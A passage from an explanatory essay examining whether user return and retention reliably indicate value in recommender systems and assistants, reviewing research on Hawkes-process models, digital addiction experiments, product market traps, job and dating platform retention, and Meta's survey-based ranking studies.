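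In a paper written at Meta, Agarwal and colleagues object that in Kleinberg's model a person either visits or stays away. In their own model, people visit more or less often depending on how earlier visits went, and both impulse and value can bring them back. Their case for return therefore depends on the impulsive pull of a session wearing off sooner than the pull of having got something useful from it, not on every visit being a considered choice.

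They represent visits as a *Hawkes process*, which is a model of events that make further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with its aftershocks. In simplified notation,

visit rate = μ + the sum, over past visits, of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

where s is the time since each past visit. The terms have the following meanings:

- μ is the background rate of visits that no earlier visit triggered.
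- α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session triggers directly through its moreishness, and β₁ is how fast this impulsive pull fades.
- α₂ is the average number that it triggers through its value, and β₂ is how fast that pull fades.

The researchers assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, because people may get bored if only moreishness is keeping them engaged.

Both α₁ and α₂ depend on what the person saw. The model describes each item with a list of numbers that represent its features, and each user with two such lists, one for what they find moreish and one for what they value. Multiplying an item's numbers by the matching numbers for a user, and adding up the results, gives a score between −1 and 1 for how well the two fit. For a whole session, the researchers average the items first. They then convert the score to a strength between 0 and 0.5:

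strength = (score + 1) ÷ 4

A session that scores 0.6 for moreishness and −0.6 for value therefore has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1. The limit of 0.5 on each stops visits from triggering more and more visits without end.

Suppose that β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in most of the researchers' simulations. This session directly triggers half a visit on average, and impulse is responsible for 80% of that (0.4 out of 0.5). But the two pulls fade at different speeds. The number of triggered visits still to come after two units of time is

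from impulse: 0.4 × e^(−8) ≈ 0.0001

from value: 0.1 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.0135

So impulse causes only about 1% of the triggered visits after that point. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a week, the impulsive pull halves about every 29 hours and the valued pull about every five days.

This is a good argument for paying more attention to later returns, as Turley does with his three-month measure. But less than 3% of the visits that this session triggers come after two units of time, so there is little left to measure by then. At the simulations' background rate of 0.3, there would be about 50 background visits between two and four units after the session for every visit the session directly triggered.

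Several production systems reward shorter gaps between visits, which gives the most weight to the period when impulse is strongest. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues found that users returned sooner after longer sessions, whether they set the cutoff for a long session at 2 minutes, 38 minutes, or anywhere between. Staying and returning are evidently not independent signals there, and a return two or three hours sooner could come from impulse or a considered choice.

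### What the theorem requires

A company that adopted this model wouldn't have to discard the early returns. It could estimate both pulls from the full record of visits by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed visit times most probable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two pulls are *identifiable*, meaning that two different sets of values can't produce the same pattern of triggered visits. Their proof relies on an older result that if a curve is the sum of two exponentials that fade at different speeds, there is only one way to break it down into those two parts. They also show that the estimates get closer to the true values as the data grows.

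The result depends on several conditions:

- The impulsive and valued pulls must fade at different speeds.
- The company must already know the features of each item, and the strength of each pull must depend on them in a simple, known way.
- What people see must not depend on when they visited in the past.
- Sessions must be varied enough to reveal a user's response to every feature, and there must be at least one period in which the user would see the same items whenever they arrived.

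The condition about past visits is hard to meet because recommenders usually personalize what they show. Kuaishou's RLUR, for instance, takes account of a user's recent behavior. A company that used the estimates to choose content would also break the condition, since the estimates come from past visit times. It could show some people random items while it collected data, but this may drive users away.

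Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on one simulated user at a time. The simulation had 1,000 items with ten features each, and every session contained one to six items chosen at random. The estimates improved as the researchers added data in batches of 1,000 sessions.

Another test used 1,024 batches, or about a million sessions, and varied how fast the impulsive pull faded. When both pulls faded at the same speed, the method still estimated that speed and the background rate reasonably well, but it made very large errors about what the user found moreish and what they valued. These errors fell sharply as the difference between the speeds grew, and leveled off when the impulsive pull faded four times as fast as the other.

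Somebody who opened an app ten times a day would need about 270 years to supply a million sessions. The researchers suggest pooling the records of people who behave very similarly, which is more realistic but requires the company to know who is similar.

They also compared recommendations based on the estimated value with recommendations based on engagement, which they assumed to reflect moreishness and value equally. The value-based recommendations reached the highest possible score of 0.5 throughout. The engagement-based recommendations scored much lower when the user's two sets of tastes conflicted, and lost almost half of the possible score even when the conflict was small. They also scored badly when few of the available items suited what the user valued.

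The size of that drop partly reflects how the researchers built the test. The simulated items fall into ten clusters, each built around a single feature, so a small change in the user's tastes can switch the top recommendations from one cluster to another. More importantly, the score is α₂, the strength of the valued pull, and the simulation defines a session's benefit to the user as its slower effect on later visits. The tests, which involved no real users, show that the method can find this effect when the model is correct, but they can't show that real people benefit from whatever has a slow effect on their visits.

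### Whether the slow pull is value

The theorem separates a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Treating the slow pull as value is an assumption about people, and the mathematics would be the same if that assumption were wrong. The table uses the earlier session, with an impulsive strength of 0.4 and a valued strength of 0.1, and shows what share of the triggered visits impulse would cause if it faded at other speeds.

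| Speed at which impulse fades | All triggered visits | Those after 1 unit of time | Those after 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as fast as value | 80% | 17% | 1% |
| As fast as value | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half as fast as value | 80% | 87% | 92% |

Waiting doesn't help if impulse fades as fast as value, and it makes matters worse if impulse fades more slowly. In that case, a company using this method would label the impulsive pull "value" and recommend more of whatever produced it. This could well happen with habits, which often fade slowly. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, in which people may come or stay away regardless of their experience on the platform, so their model omits the kind of return that would most weaken the argument.

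The model can also undervalue a session that helped the user. When a student passes an exam and stops using an assistant, the last session has no lasting effect on later visits, so the model would treat it as having little value. Entertainment services may not often face this problem, since people rarely finish with entertainment for good, but it is more serious for a product that people use to solve problems.

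Agarwal and colleagues accept that their assumptions won't hold exactly, and that some people may keep returning even when a platform isn't serving their long-term goals. They argue that, across many users, return should still give better "directional" information about value than engagement does. They cite earlier evidence of a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention. Part of that evidence comes from Netflix, which reported that retention rose with viewing time. This finding relates return to engagement and doesn't include a separate measure of what members valued.

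For some content, it is still plausible that coming back is a more considered choice than staying. If a misleading headline gets a click today but makes people less inclined to come back next month, long-term return is the better guide. The argument is much less convincing for a product that people use out of habit. Rewarding return could then favor habit, and a company could do worse than if it used engagement, which at least reflects both habit and immediate appeal.

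Nor do Agarwal and colleagues recommend maximizing return itself. They want to use return to estimate what people value, and then recommend that. They warn that a company could increase its number of daily users by making each session so engaging that impulse keeps bringing people back. In their model, if sessions are always alike, the average visit rate is

μ ÷ (1 − α₁ − α₂)

With a background rate of 0.3, sessions with an impulsive strength of 0.4 and a valued strength of 0.1 produce 0.6 visits per unit of time. Sessions with an impulsive strength of 0.1 and a valued strength of 0.3 produce 0.5. A system that counted visits would choose the more impulsive sessions because they produce 20% more visits, although each of the less impulsive sessions is worth three times as much to the user. The researchers add that the best long-run policy might still include some moreish content, since people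 get nothing from a valuable item if they don't visit.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models the same conflict but treats the decision to visit a platform like any other choice. Each option has an *enrichment*, its real benefit to the person, and a *temptation*, its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and their options always include something they could do off the platform. Temptation can therefore draw someone to a platform just as it draws them to a particular video.

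Suppose a student gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75. Studying has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3, for a total of 4.5. A cat video with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8 gets 6.5, so the student watches the video. A dry lecture with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 2 gets only 2.75. The lecture is the better recommendation because the student will turn it down and go back to studying. For someone whose alternative is online gambling, the best recommendation might be a popular science program that is tempting enough to keep them on the platform.

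Anwar and colleagues separate enrichment from temptation by comparing people's choices with their ratings, on the assumption that people are more reflective when they rate something than when they choose it. They also need an estimate of how enriching people's alternatives are, which they suggest getting from short surveys. Their method beat recommendations based on clicks or ratings in simulations, including some that used film ratings from MovieLens. MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people turned down, so the researchers simulated the choices and assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings.

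## Habit, craving and lock-in: returning without benefit

A person may return to an app because it is part of their morning routine, because they feel an urge they would rather not have, or because all their friends use it. The second premise of the argument for trusting return can still hold if these causes are weak, fade before a company measures return, or can be separated from value. The three causes differ in the evidence about them and in the observations that would reveal them.

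### Telling the causes apart

Economists call it *habit formation* when using something now makes a person use it more later. A person has a *self-control problem* if they use something more than they would have chosen in advance. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on social media, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) treat addiction as the combination of the two, in which poor self-control increases use now and habit formation then increases later use.

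*Craving* is a strong urge to use something, often set off by a cue such as the sound of a notification. *Compulsion* is repeated use, driven by craving or loss of control, that continues although the person wants to stop or is being harmed. In a record of visits, all four can look like someone who comes often. Telling them apart takes other observations:

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
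| Habit | Use stays lower for weeks after a temporary reason to cut down has gone |
| Self-control problem | The person limits their own later use, or would pay to be able to |
| Craving | A cue sets off an urge that is stronger than the enjoyment that follows |
| Compulsion | Use continues after serious attempts to stop, or as the harm grows |

Habit can be harmless. Allcott and colleagues point out that it can reflect learning or investment, as when someone who has learned to use a budgeting tool finds it easier to use again. Habit becomes a problem when it combines with poor self-control.

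The DSM-5, psychiatrists' main diagnostic manual, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but doesn't list social media addiction. Survey answers are hard to interpret without a diagnosis to compare them with. Allcott and colleagues report a survey of about 1,900 American adults. Over 70% said they often or always checked their phones on waking, and 41% said they often or always had at least one experience that the researchers class as a sign of severe addiction. Yet most said their phone made their life better, and 19% said it made their life worse. About 40% wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while about 42% didn't want to change it.

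### Wanting and liking

People can crave something more without enjoying it more. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation in 1993. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how certain dopamine systems in the brain produce "wanting", the pull toward a reward, but not "liking", the pleasure of having it. In some people, drugs make these systems more sensitive for a long time, so the drug attracts them more strongly even though they like it no better.

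*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links wanting to the anticipation of a reward and liking to the outcome. This kind of wanting can be unconscious, and it need not be pleasant or serve any goal.

This is a problem for treating return as evidence of value, because people decide to open an app while anticipating the visit. Return should therefore reflect wanting, while a survey after the visit comes closer to measuring liking. If wanting grows and liking doesn't, retention will rise but users will be no more satisfied.

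It isn't clear how far this applies to apps. The theory is about drugs, and Robinson and Berridge discuss only a potential role for sensitization in behavioral addictions. Other theories explain addiction by habit or by impaired control of impulses. Researchers also disagree about whether craving matters much in addiction and whether addiction is ever truly compulsive. Most people who try recreational drugs or potentially addictive behaviors come to little harm, according to *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*. Wanting without liking could therefore explain why the heaviest users of an app keep returning, but have little to do with everyone else. However, researchers have begun to measure wanting and liking separately in users of AI companions.

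### Whether an addict's return reveals a preference

Economists disagree about whether addiction is a mistake. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 model of *rational addiction*, people know that using something today will make them want it more tomorrow, and they take this into account. On this view, someone who plays a game every night has weighed the pleasure against the later harm, including the difficulty of stopping, and prefers to play. Their return therefore reveals a preference even if they are addicted.

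Models of *present bias* start from the observation that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. A player might decide every morning to stop at one game, then play five every night. Their return shows what they wanted at night, which differs from what they would have chosen that morning.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, combine the two views in one model so that an experiment can decide between them. Habit builds up from past use:

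habit next period = ρ × (habit now + use now)

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that habit lasts longer. More habit makes further use more attractive. At the moment of choosing, temptation adds to the benefit that people perceive:

perceived benefit = actual benefit + γ × use

Here γ is the strength of the temptation. People may also underestimate how tempted they will be, and they may show what the researchers call *projection bias*, giving too little weight to the habit they are building. Rational addiction is the special case in which temptation is zero and people fully account for habit.

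That special case makes two predictions that experiments can test. Rational addicts gain nothing from a device that restricts their later choices, since they already choose what they prefer. If they learn that use will soon become more expensive, they should cut down at once, because a weaker habit will make the expensive period easier.

### Paying people to use their phones less

In the spring of 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Of the 2,053 people still taking part when the treatments began, 1,938 finished the 12-week study.

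The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other:

- *The bonus.* A quarter of participants could earn $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at about $2.50 for each hour they didn't use the apps. They learned about it three weeks before it began.
- *The limits.* About 60% of participants could use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day. When someone reached a limit, the app closed, and most people either had to wait before they could extend it or couldn't extend it at all.

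The bonus cut app use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes less per day than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Because the difference outlasted the payments, it is good evidence of habit.

People expected this. Their forecasts of their app use after the bonus closely matched their actual use. But they barely cut down in the three weeks before the bonus began. Any reduction was small, about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. Apparently they understood that use today leads to use tomorrow but didn't act on it.

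The researchers neither required nor rewarded setting limits, but 78% of the people who could set them chose limits that restricted their app use, and kept them into the final weeks. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, whereas rational addicts wouldn't pay for it. Participants in the control group used the apps for about six minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

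To estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, the researchers had to add back the effect of habit. Suppose that temptation adds 20 minutes a day, and that each extra minute of regular use leads to another half-minute through habit. The 20 minutes lead to 10 more, those lead to 5, and so on, for a total of 40. The study estimated 22 minutes without habit and 48 with it. By this estimate, self-control problems cause 31% of use.

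The estimate depends on the model, including an assumption about how habit fades, but alternative assumptions mostly raise it. Weighting the unrepresentative sample to resemble the American population also raises it. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues think the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. The study also took place early in the pandemic, before the boom in short videos.

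The result is fairly damaging to the second premise. Self-control problems account for nearly a third of use, so they aren't a weak cause. Their effect is also uneven, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. But the experiment measured minutes, so it doesn't show that a third of *returns* come from poor self-control. Some of the extra time could come from people staying too long on visits they were right to make.

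Habit also won't necessarily fade if a company waits longer to measure return. Four to six weeks after the payments ended, about a fifth of the original effect remained, so a habit does weaken when nothing renews it. But opening an app every day renews the habit, so it could still be at full strength even at Turley's three-month mark.

People can use a platform too much and still get a great deal of value from it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American social media users. They cite estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and over $300 billion of benefit a year. These figures suggest that many people who return too often would still be worse off if they lost access entirely.

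### What behavioral logs can show about addiction

Platforms have far more data than any survey, so it would be convenient if they could detect addiction from behavior alone. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, try to do this with two public sets of short-video records. One covers 10,000 volunteers, and the other covers 1,411 users of Kuaishou. They fit the equation

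preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a discounted total of earlier watching in the same session. The parameter a is the benefit of starting to watch, b is how fast that benefit wears off, and w is how much earlier watching strengthens the appeal of the current video. The researchers call w the strength of addiction.

Both datasets had a w above zero. Sessions became more appealing for an estimated 6.7 minutes among the volunteers and 4.9 minutes on Kuaishou before fatigue set in. Shopping records showed almost no such pattern. Among the volunteers, those who watched least had a w close to zero.

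The pattern may be real, but calling it addiction goes well beyond the data. Xu and colleagues had no measure of how much people benefited from a video, so they built one:

preference = predicted chance of a click + share of the video watched

Both parts measure engagement, so a positive w means that people who have been watching tend to click on and finish more of what comes next. This could be because they feel a growing compulsion or because the app's recommendations had come to match their mood. The equation comes from the rational tradition, in which even a strongly addicted person may be doing what they prefer.

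Xu and colleagues' method also covers too short a time scale. It starts a new session after a gap of 60 minutes and resets the running total, so it can't explain why people come back the next day. Even within a session, it discounts earlier videos steeply, with each counting a tenth as much as the next, so the supposed stock of addiction consists mostly of a single video. Allcott and colleagues, however, found habits that lasted for weeks.

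Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to simulate users, using the fitted equation as its reward, and tested rankings that mix more categories of video. In the simulation, the added variety shortened the absorbing phase from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and pushed w below zero. The researchers recommend such rankings for teenagers. For adults, they suggest that a company could use the same findings to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout".

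Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, approach the problem from the other direction, by specifying what goes on inside the user and simulating the behavior that results. Their user has a habitual system, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, and a goal-directed system, which plans ahead. The value of an action is

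β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Suppose that opening an app has a planned value of −2, because the person knows the evening will go to waste, and a habitual value of 8. Going for a walk has a planned value of 5 and a habitual value of 1. For someone who gives planned value a weight β of 0.8, the walk has a combined value of 4.2 and the app 0. For someone with a β of 0.3, the app has a combined value of 5 and the walk 2.2. Each choice has the same consequences for both people, but only the more habitual one returns to the app.

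Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender designed only to maximize engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mainly ended up choosing short-term rewards too often. Those for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left the platform. Retention would therefore have been highest among the users whom the platform served worst. The simulations involved no real users, and the result follows partly from the researchers' assumption that long sessions have harmful aftereffects. But if a platform's users did behave this way, their return would be a sign of harm, and the company couldn't rule this out by counting visits.

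A company can learn more from its logs if it also runs an experiment. It could give a randomly chosen group of users a temporary reason to stay away, then compare their later use with that of other users. A difference that lasted after the incentive ended would indicate habit, as it did with the bonus. Logs may also contain signs that people are struggling to cut back, such as setting a time limit and repeatedly overriding it, or deleting an app and reinstalling it days later. These signs are only suggestive, and many people who regret their use never try to limit it.

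Allcott and colleagues separate addictive features from merely engaging ones by what people would choose in advance. After using an engaging feature, people are happy to allow themselves more of it in the future, whereas after using an addictive one they would like to restrict their future use. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend, and there is usually no record of what people would have chosen in advance. The researchers say that regulators and courts need more research to distinguish the two.

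### Returning because other people do

Someone with perfect self-control may still return to a service they would rather be without, because it has become hard to leave. Some of these *switching costs* are private, such as losing saved files or learning a new tool. Remembering a user's projects makes an assistant more useful but, as a side effect, also makes it harder to leave. The returns that Turley credits to personalization could come from better answers or from a history that people can't take elsewhere.

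Leaving a service can also be harder because of what everyone else does. A service has *network effects* if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a messaging app does. A larger network can also make life worse for people who don't join, because they miss invitations and conversations. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can keep people on a platform they wish didn't exist.

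Suppose that a student's life without a platform has a value of 0. Once everyone else has joined, staying off it is worth −40 to the student because of what they miss, while using it is worth −10. Then

benefit of using it, given that others do = −10 − (−40) = 30

benefit of its existence = −10 − 0 = −10

A student can use a platform every day and still be better off if nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. It can occur without addiction, impulsiveness or mistaken beliefs. In such a trap, daily use doesn't show that the student benefits from the platform, only that they prefer using it to quitting while everyone else stays. To judge the benefit, we have to compare using the platform with a world in which it doesn't exist.

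The researchers tested the idea in 2023 with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students had a reason to answer honestly because some might receive a real offer based on their answers. Later questions described different scenarios for what other students would do. In the last one, all participating students at the university would deactivate their accounts together, and students could either ask for money or offer to pay for this to happen. The researchers said they would carry this out if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students.

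| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user leaves after others have also been paid to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves together (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves together (nonusers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The difference between the top two rows reflects network effects, since a platform is worth less when fewer friends are on it. The change from users needing to be paid to being willing to pay indicates a trap. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence. Map apps, which should do little harm to people who don't use them, had a large positive value in the same test, so the way the researchers asked doesn't by itself explain the result.

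Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that students who kept using a platform they wanted gone from their circle most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason. It made up 40% of answers for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. Addiction came up less often.

Estimates of how many people are trapped depend on the question. When asked directly, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Only 33% of TikTok users said the same about TikTok, far below the 60% who valued a shared four-week break. Some may like a month off but not want to lose the app forever. Students are also a special case because so much of their social life centers on one campus.

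This cause of return doesn't fade with time, unlike curiosity about a new product. Waiting three months won't help if the student's friends are still there, and neither will a pause before opening the app, because the student has good reason to open it. It is also hard to measure by studying one person at a time. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps more when TikTok disappeared for everyone than when they alone gave it up. So an experiment in which a few users leave will understate how good their alternatives would be if everyone left.

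Companies can strengthen the trap and raise return by making nonuse worse, for example by tying a messaging app to a social network or by making nonusers conspicuous. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone's green message bubbles, which make it obvious when someone is texting a person without an iPhone. Such a change could do well in an A/B test, but a metric based on users would miss much of the harm, because it falls on people who don't use the product.

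### Leaving because it worked

The opposite mistake is to treat departure as failure. A person may stop using a service because they have found a job, learned enough Spanish or fixed the sink. Retention metrics count these people as lost, along with those who gave up.

On Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service, a recruiter looks through recommended candidates and messages some of them, and a candidate who replies may become a match. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) observed that people with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while further matches made little difference to those who already had several. The old ranking favored candidates who were likely to match, so recruiters kept seeing the same popular candidates.

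The researchers raised the scores of candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages, if they were a reasonable fit for the job. The boost shrank as a candidate appeared near the top of more rankings. They tested the change for four weeks in late 2025. Each group had about 3,000 recruiters, and roughly 20,000 candidates were exposed to each group.

The odds that a candidate would leave were about 4% lower with the new ranking. If the change had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. There were also 5.4% more matches, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

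A candidate counted as having left if they logged in during the four weeks before the test but not during it. That includes candidates who stopped looking because they had accepted an offer. The study reports no hiring figures, so its results can't show how many candidates left because they had found a job.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people use a job service. With the current ranking, 100 find a job and leave, 300 give up and leave, and 600 stay. With a better ranking, 200 find a job, 250 give up, and 550 stay. More people are hired and fewer give up, but retention falls from 60% to 55%, so a company that compared the two rankings by retention would reject the better one.

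Ute and colleagues' change may still be good for candidates, because it is aimed at people whom recruiters rarely see. Someone who leaves without having received any messages has more likely given up than been hired, so a higher return rate in that group could well be a good sign. Among people who have had many interviews, the same increase might mean that the interviews are not leading to jobs.

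Online dating has the same difficulty. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) found that people with more matches on a large Japanese dating platform were more likely to stay for the next month. The first few matches made the most difference, after which the effect leveled off. Their method, MRet, estimates how each person's likelihood of staying changes with the number of matches, and recommends the pairs that would raise retention most on both sides.

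Suppose one more match would raise a neglected user's chance of staying from 50% to 65%, and a popular user's from 90% to 91%. MRet gives priority to the neglected user, which seems fairer than showing everyone the same few popular people. However, the popular user's next match might be the person they end up living with. MRet would assign almost no gain to that match, and if the couple then left the platform, it would count two losses. Kishimoto and colleagues call retention the ultimate goal for most platforms and link it to subscription revenue, but they don't distinguish people who leave with a partner from people who leave disappointed.

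Return is easier to interpret when a need recurs. People need to eat every week, so someone who abandons a meal planner probably found it unhelpful or found something better. A job search is supposed to end, so it is harder to tell why someone stops using a job site. General assistants serve both kinds of need. The same person may plan meals with ChatGPT every Sunday and ask it once how to contest a parking fine. If they return the next day with another question about the fine, the first answer may have failed.

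## What recommender experiments show about return and stated satisfaction

The first half of the third premise, about satisfaction, can be true even if some people come back because an answer failed. It requires only that changes which raise return also raise satisfaction on average. Platforms can check this by asking users what they thought and then seeing who returns.

### Three questions about one video

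In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three one-question surveys at Meta. Each survey appeared right after a recommended video on a large social media platform. The researchers ran the surveys separately, in 18 countries, between December 2024 and January 2025.

| What the question measures | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to return | How likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |
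| Match with interests | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Judged worth | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

The survey could follow any recommended video, including one the person had skipped. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day to watch more than a minimal amount of recommended video. Their baseline model used each person's 28 days of past activity, activity that day, reaction to the video, age group and time on the platform, along with the video's topic and creator. They added one kind of survey answer to the model at a time.

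The table gives the share of people whose return each model predicted correctly. It also gives a ranking score, which is the chance that the model rates a person who returned above one who didn't.

| Model | Accuracy, everyone | Ranking score, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history | Ranking score, people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 83.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
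| With intent to return | 83.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| With judged worth | 78.0% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 63.2% |
| With match to interests | 78.2% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 63.5% |

Only stated intent to return made a statistically significant difference in predicting return. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, far more than a like, share or comment did. Knowing whether someone thought a video was worth their time didn't help.

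That is surprising, because intent to return and judged worth overlap. Their correlation was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65), where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Bakhshi and colleagues correlated each person's average answers within a type of content, not their two answers about the same video. The correlation was 0.69 for motivational and how-to videos, but 0.51 for celebrities, technology and fashion, where intent to return followed people's interests more closely than their judgment of worth.

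### Why judged worth added nothing

Perhaps return depends on something other than whether people think they spent their time well. The figures for celebrity and fashion videos fit this explanation, as does the idea that people can want something more without liking it more. If this is right, learning from return would do little to make a system favor what people judge worthwhile, and the first half of the third premise is doubtful.

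One video may also be too small a part of someone's day to measurably affect whether they return. Suppose a person watches 100 videos a day, and each worthwhile one raises their chance of returning tomorrow by 0.05 percentage points. Replacing a feed of worthless videos with a feed of worthwhile ones would then raise that chance by five points, an enormous effect compared with the gains engineers usually report. But a survey answer about a single video would change the forecast by only 0.05 points. If about 75% of people return, and the 76,263 answers split evenly between worthwhile and not, chance alone would typically make the two groups' return rates differ by about 0.3 points, so the survey would miss the effect.

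This example assumes that the worth of one video is unrelated to the worth of the other 99. In practice, someone who found a random video worthwhile probably liked more of the rest too, so a single answer should be more informative than it is in the example. That makes the lack of any improvement harder to dismiss.

The question about intent to return also concerned a single video, yet the answers improved the predictions. But people answering it are forecasting the same behavior that the model is meant to predict. Someone who opens the app every lunchtime can truthfully answer "very likely" after a dull video, and that answer reflects their routine more than the video. The baseline model could infer regular users' routines from their past activity, but it had much less evidence about people with little history. Adding intent raised the ranking score most for that group, as we would expect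 if the answers were partly self-forecasts. One way to test this would be to ask the same people about many videos and see whether they return more on days when their answers are higher than usual for them.

There are two more ordinary explanations. The baseline model already included likes, skips and other reactions, so judged worth could affect return and still add no information beyond those reactions. The question may also be too easy to say yes to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a day-long workshop where 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms, compared what they knew. Several participants said that people rarely choose anything but the top two options on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has dealt with this by making most of its options favorable,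 from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

### Changing the whole feed

An experiment that changes everything a person sees avoids the problem of the single video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, Meta asks randomly selected viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A model learns to predict these ratings, and the ranking system modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones.

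In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, the share of high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and the share of low ratings fell by 6.84%. Retention also improved, though Meta doesn't say by how much. In the study by Bakhshi and colleagues, a user's answer to almost the same question about one video did not predict next-day return. It seems likely, then, that small differences between videos add up, and that the "worth your time" result isn't strong evidence that satisfaction and return are unrelated.

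The ratings deserve some caution because they presumably come from the same question the system learned from. They show that Meta got better at raising answers to that question. The old method of guessing people's interests was also poor. When it labeled a video as a true interest, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its positive guesses were still wrong.

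Meta's result also doesn't establish the third premise, that whatever raises return will raise satisfaction. Meta set out to raise satisfaction and found that return rose too, which is the opposite direction. A café can bring people back by serving better coffee or by handing out loyalty cards, so having many regulars doesn't show that its coffee is good.

Bakhshi and colleagues came closer to testing the premise with a 14-day A/B test that ranked videos by predicted intent to return. Their model estimated the probability that a person would give a positive answer about each video. Videos with a probability above 0.76 got a fixed boost, those below 0.38 lost points in proportion to the shortfall, and the rest kept their original scores.

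| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skipped videos | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Visits rose by only about three for every 10,000, and the margin of error nearly includes zero. Reported content fell by about 45 times as much in percentage terms. This mildly supports the premise, since a change aimed at increasing return visits also noticeably reduced complaints.

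The evidence is only mild because the researchers didn't report whether people found more of the videos worth their time. Complaints are also a narrow measure. In one Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Part of the fall in complaints also follows from the design, because the model used signs of negative feedback, among other inputs, to decide which videos to demote. A system that learned from actual visits, rather than from what people said about future visits, could also learn from visits driven by habit and fear of missing out, which a question about "posts like this" partly filters out.

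Both Meta systems depend on people who choose to answer surveys. The surveys in *Retentive Relevance* were optional and unpaid, and the researchers gave more weight to answers from groups that were less likely to respond, based on age, region, activity and time on the platform. This corrects for differences in those traits, but if dissatisfied people closed the survey more often than satisfied people with the same traits, the weighting would not correct for it.

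In a 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues described the signal as capturing "longer term user intentions". In the published version, they treat the results only as evidence about next-day return and a two-week test, and say that the results don't establish effects on what users value in the longer run.

### More return, little more satisfaction

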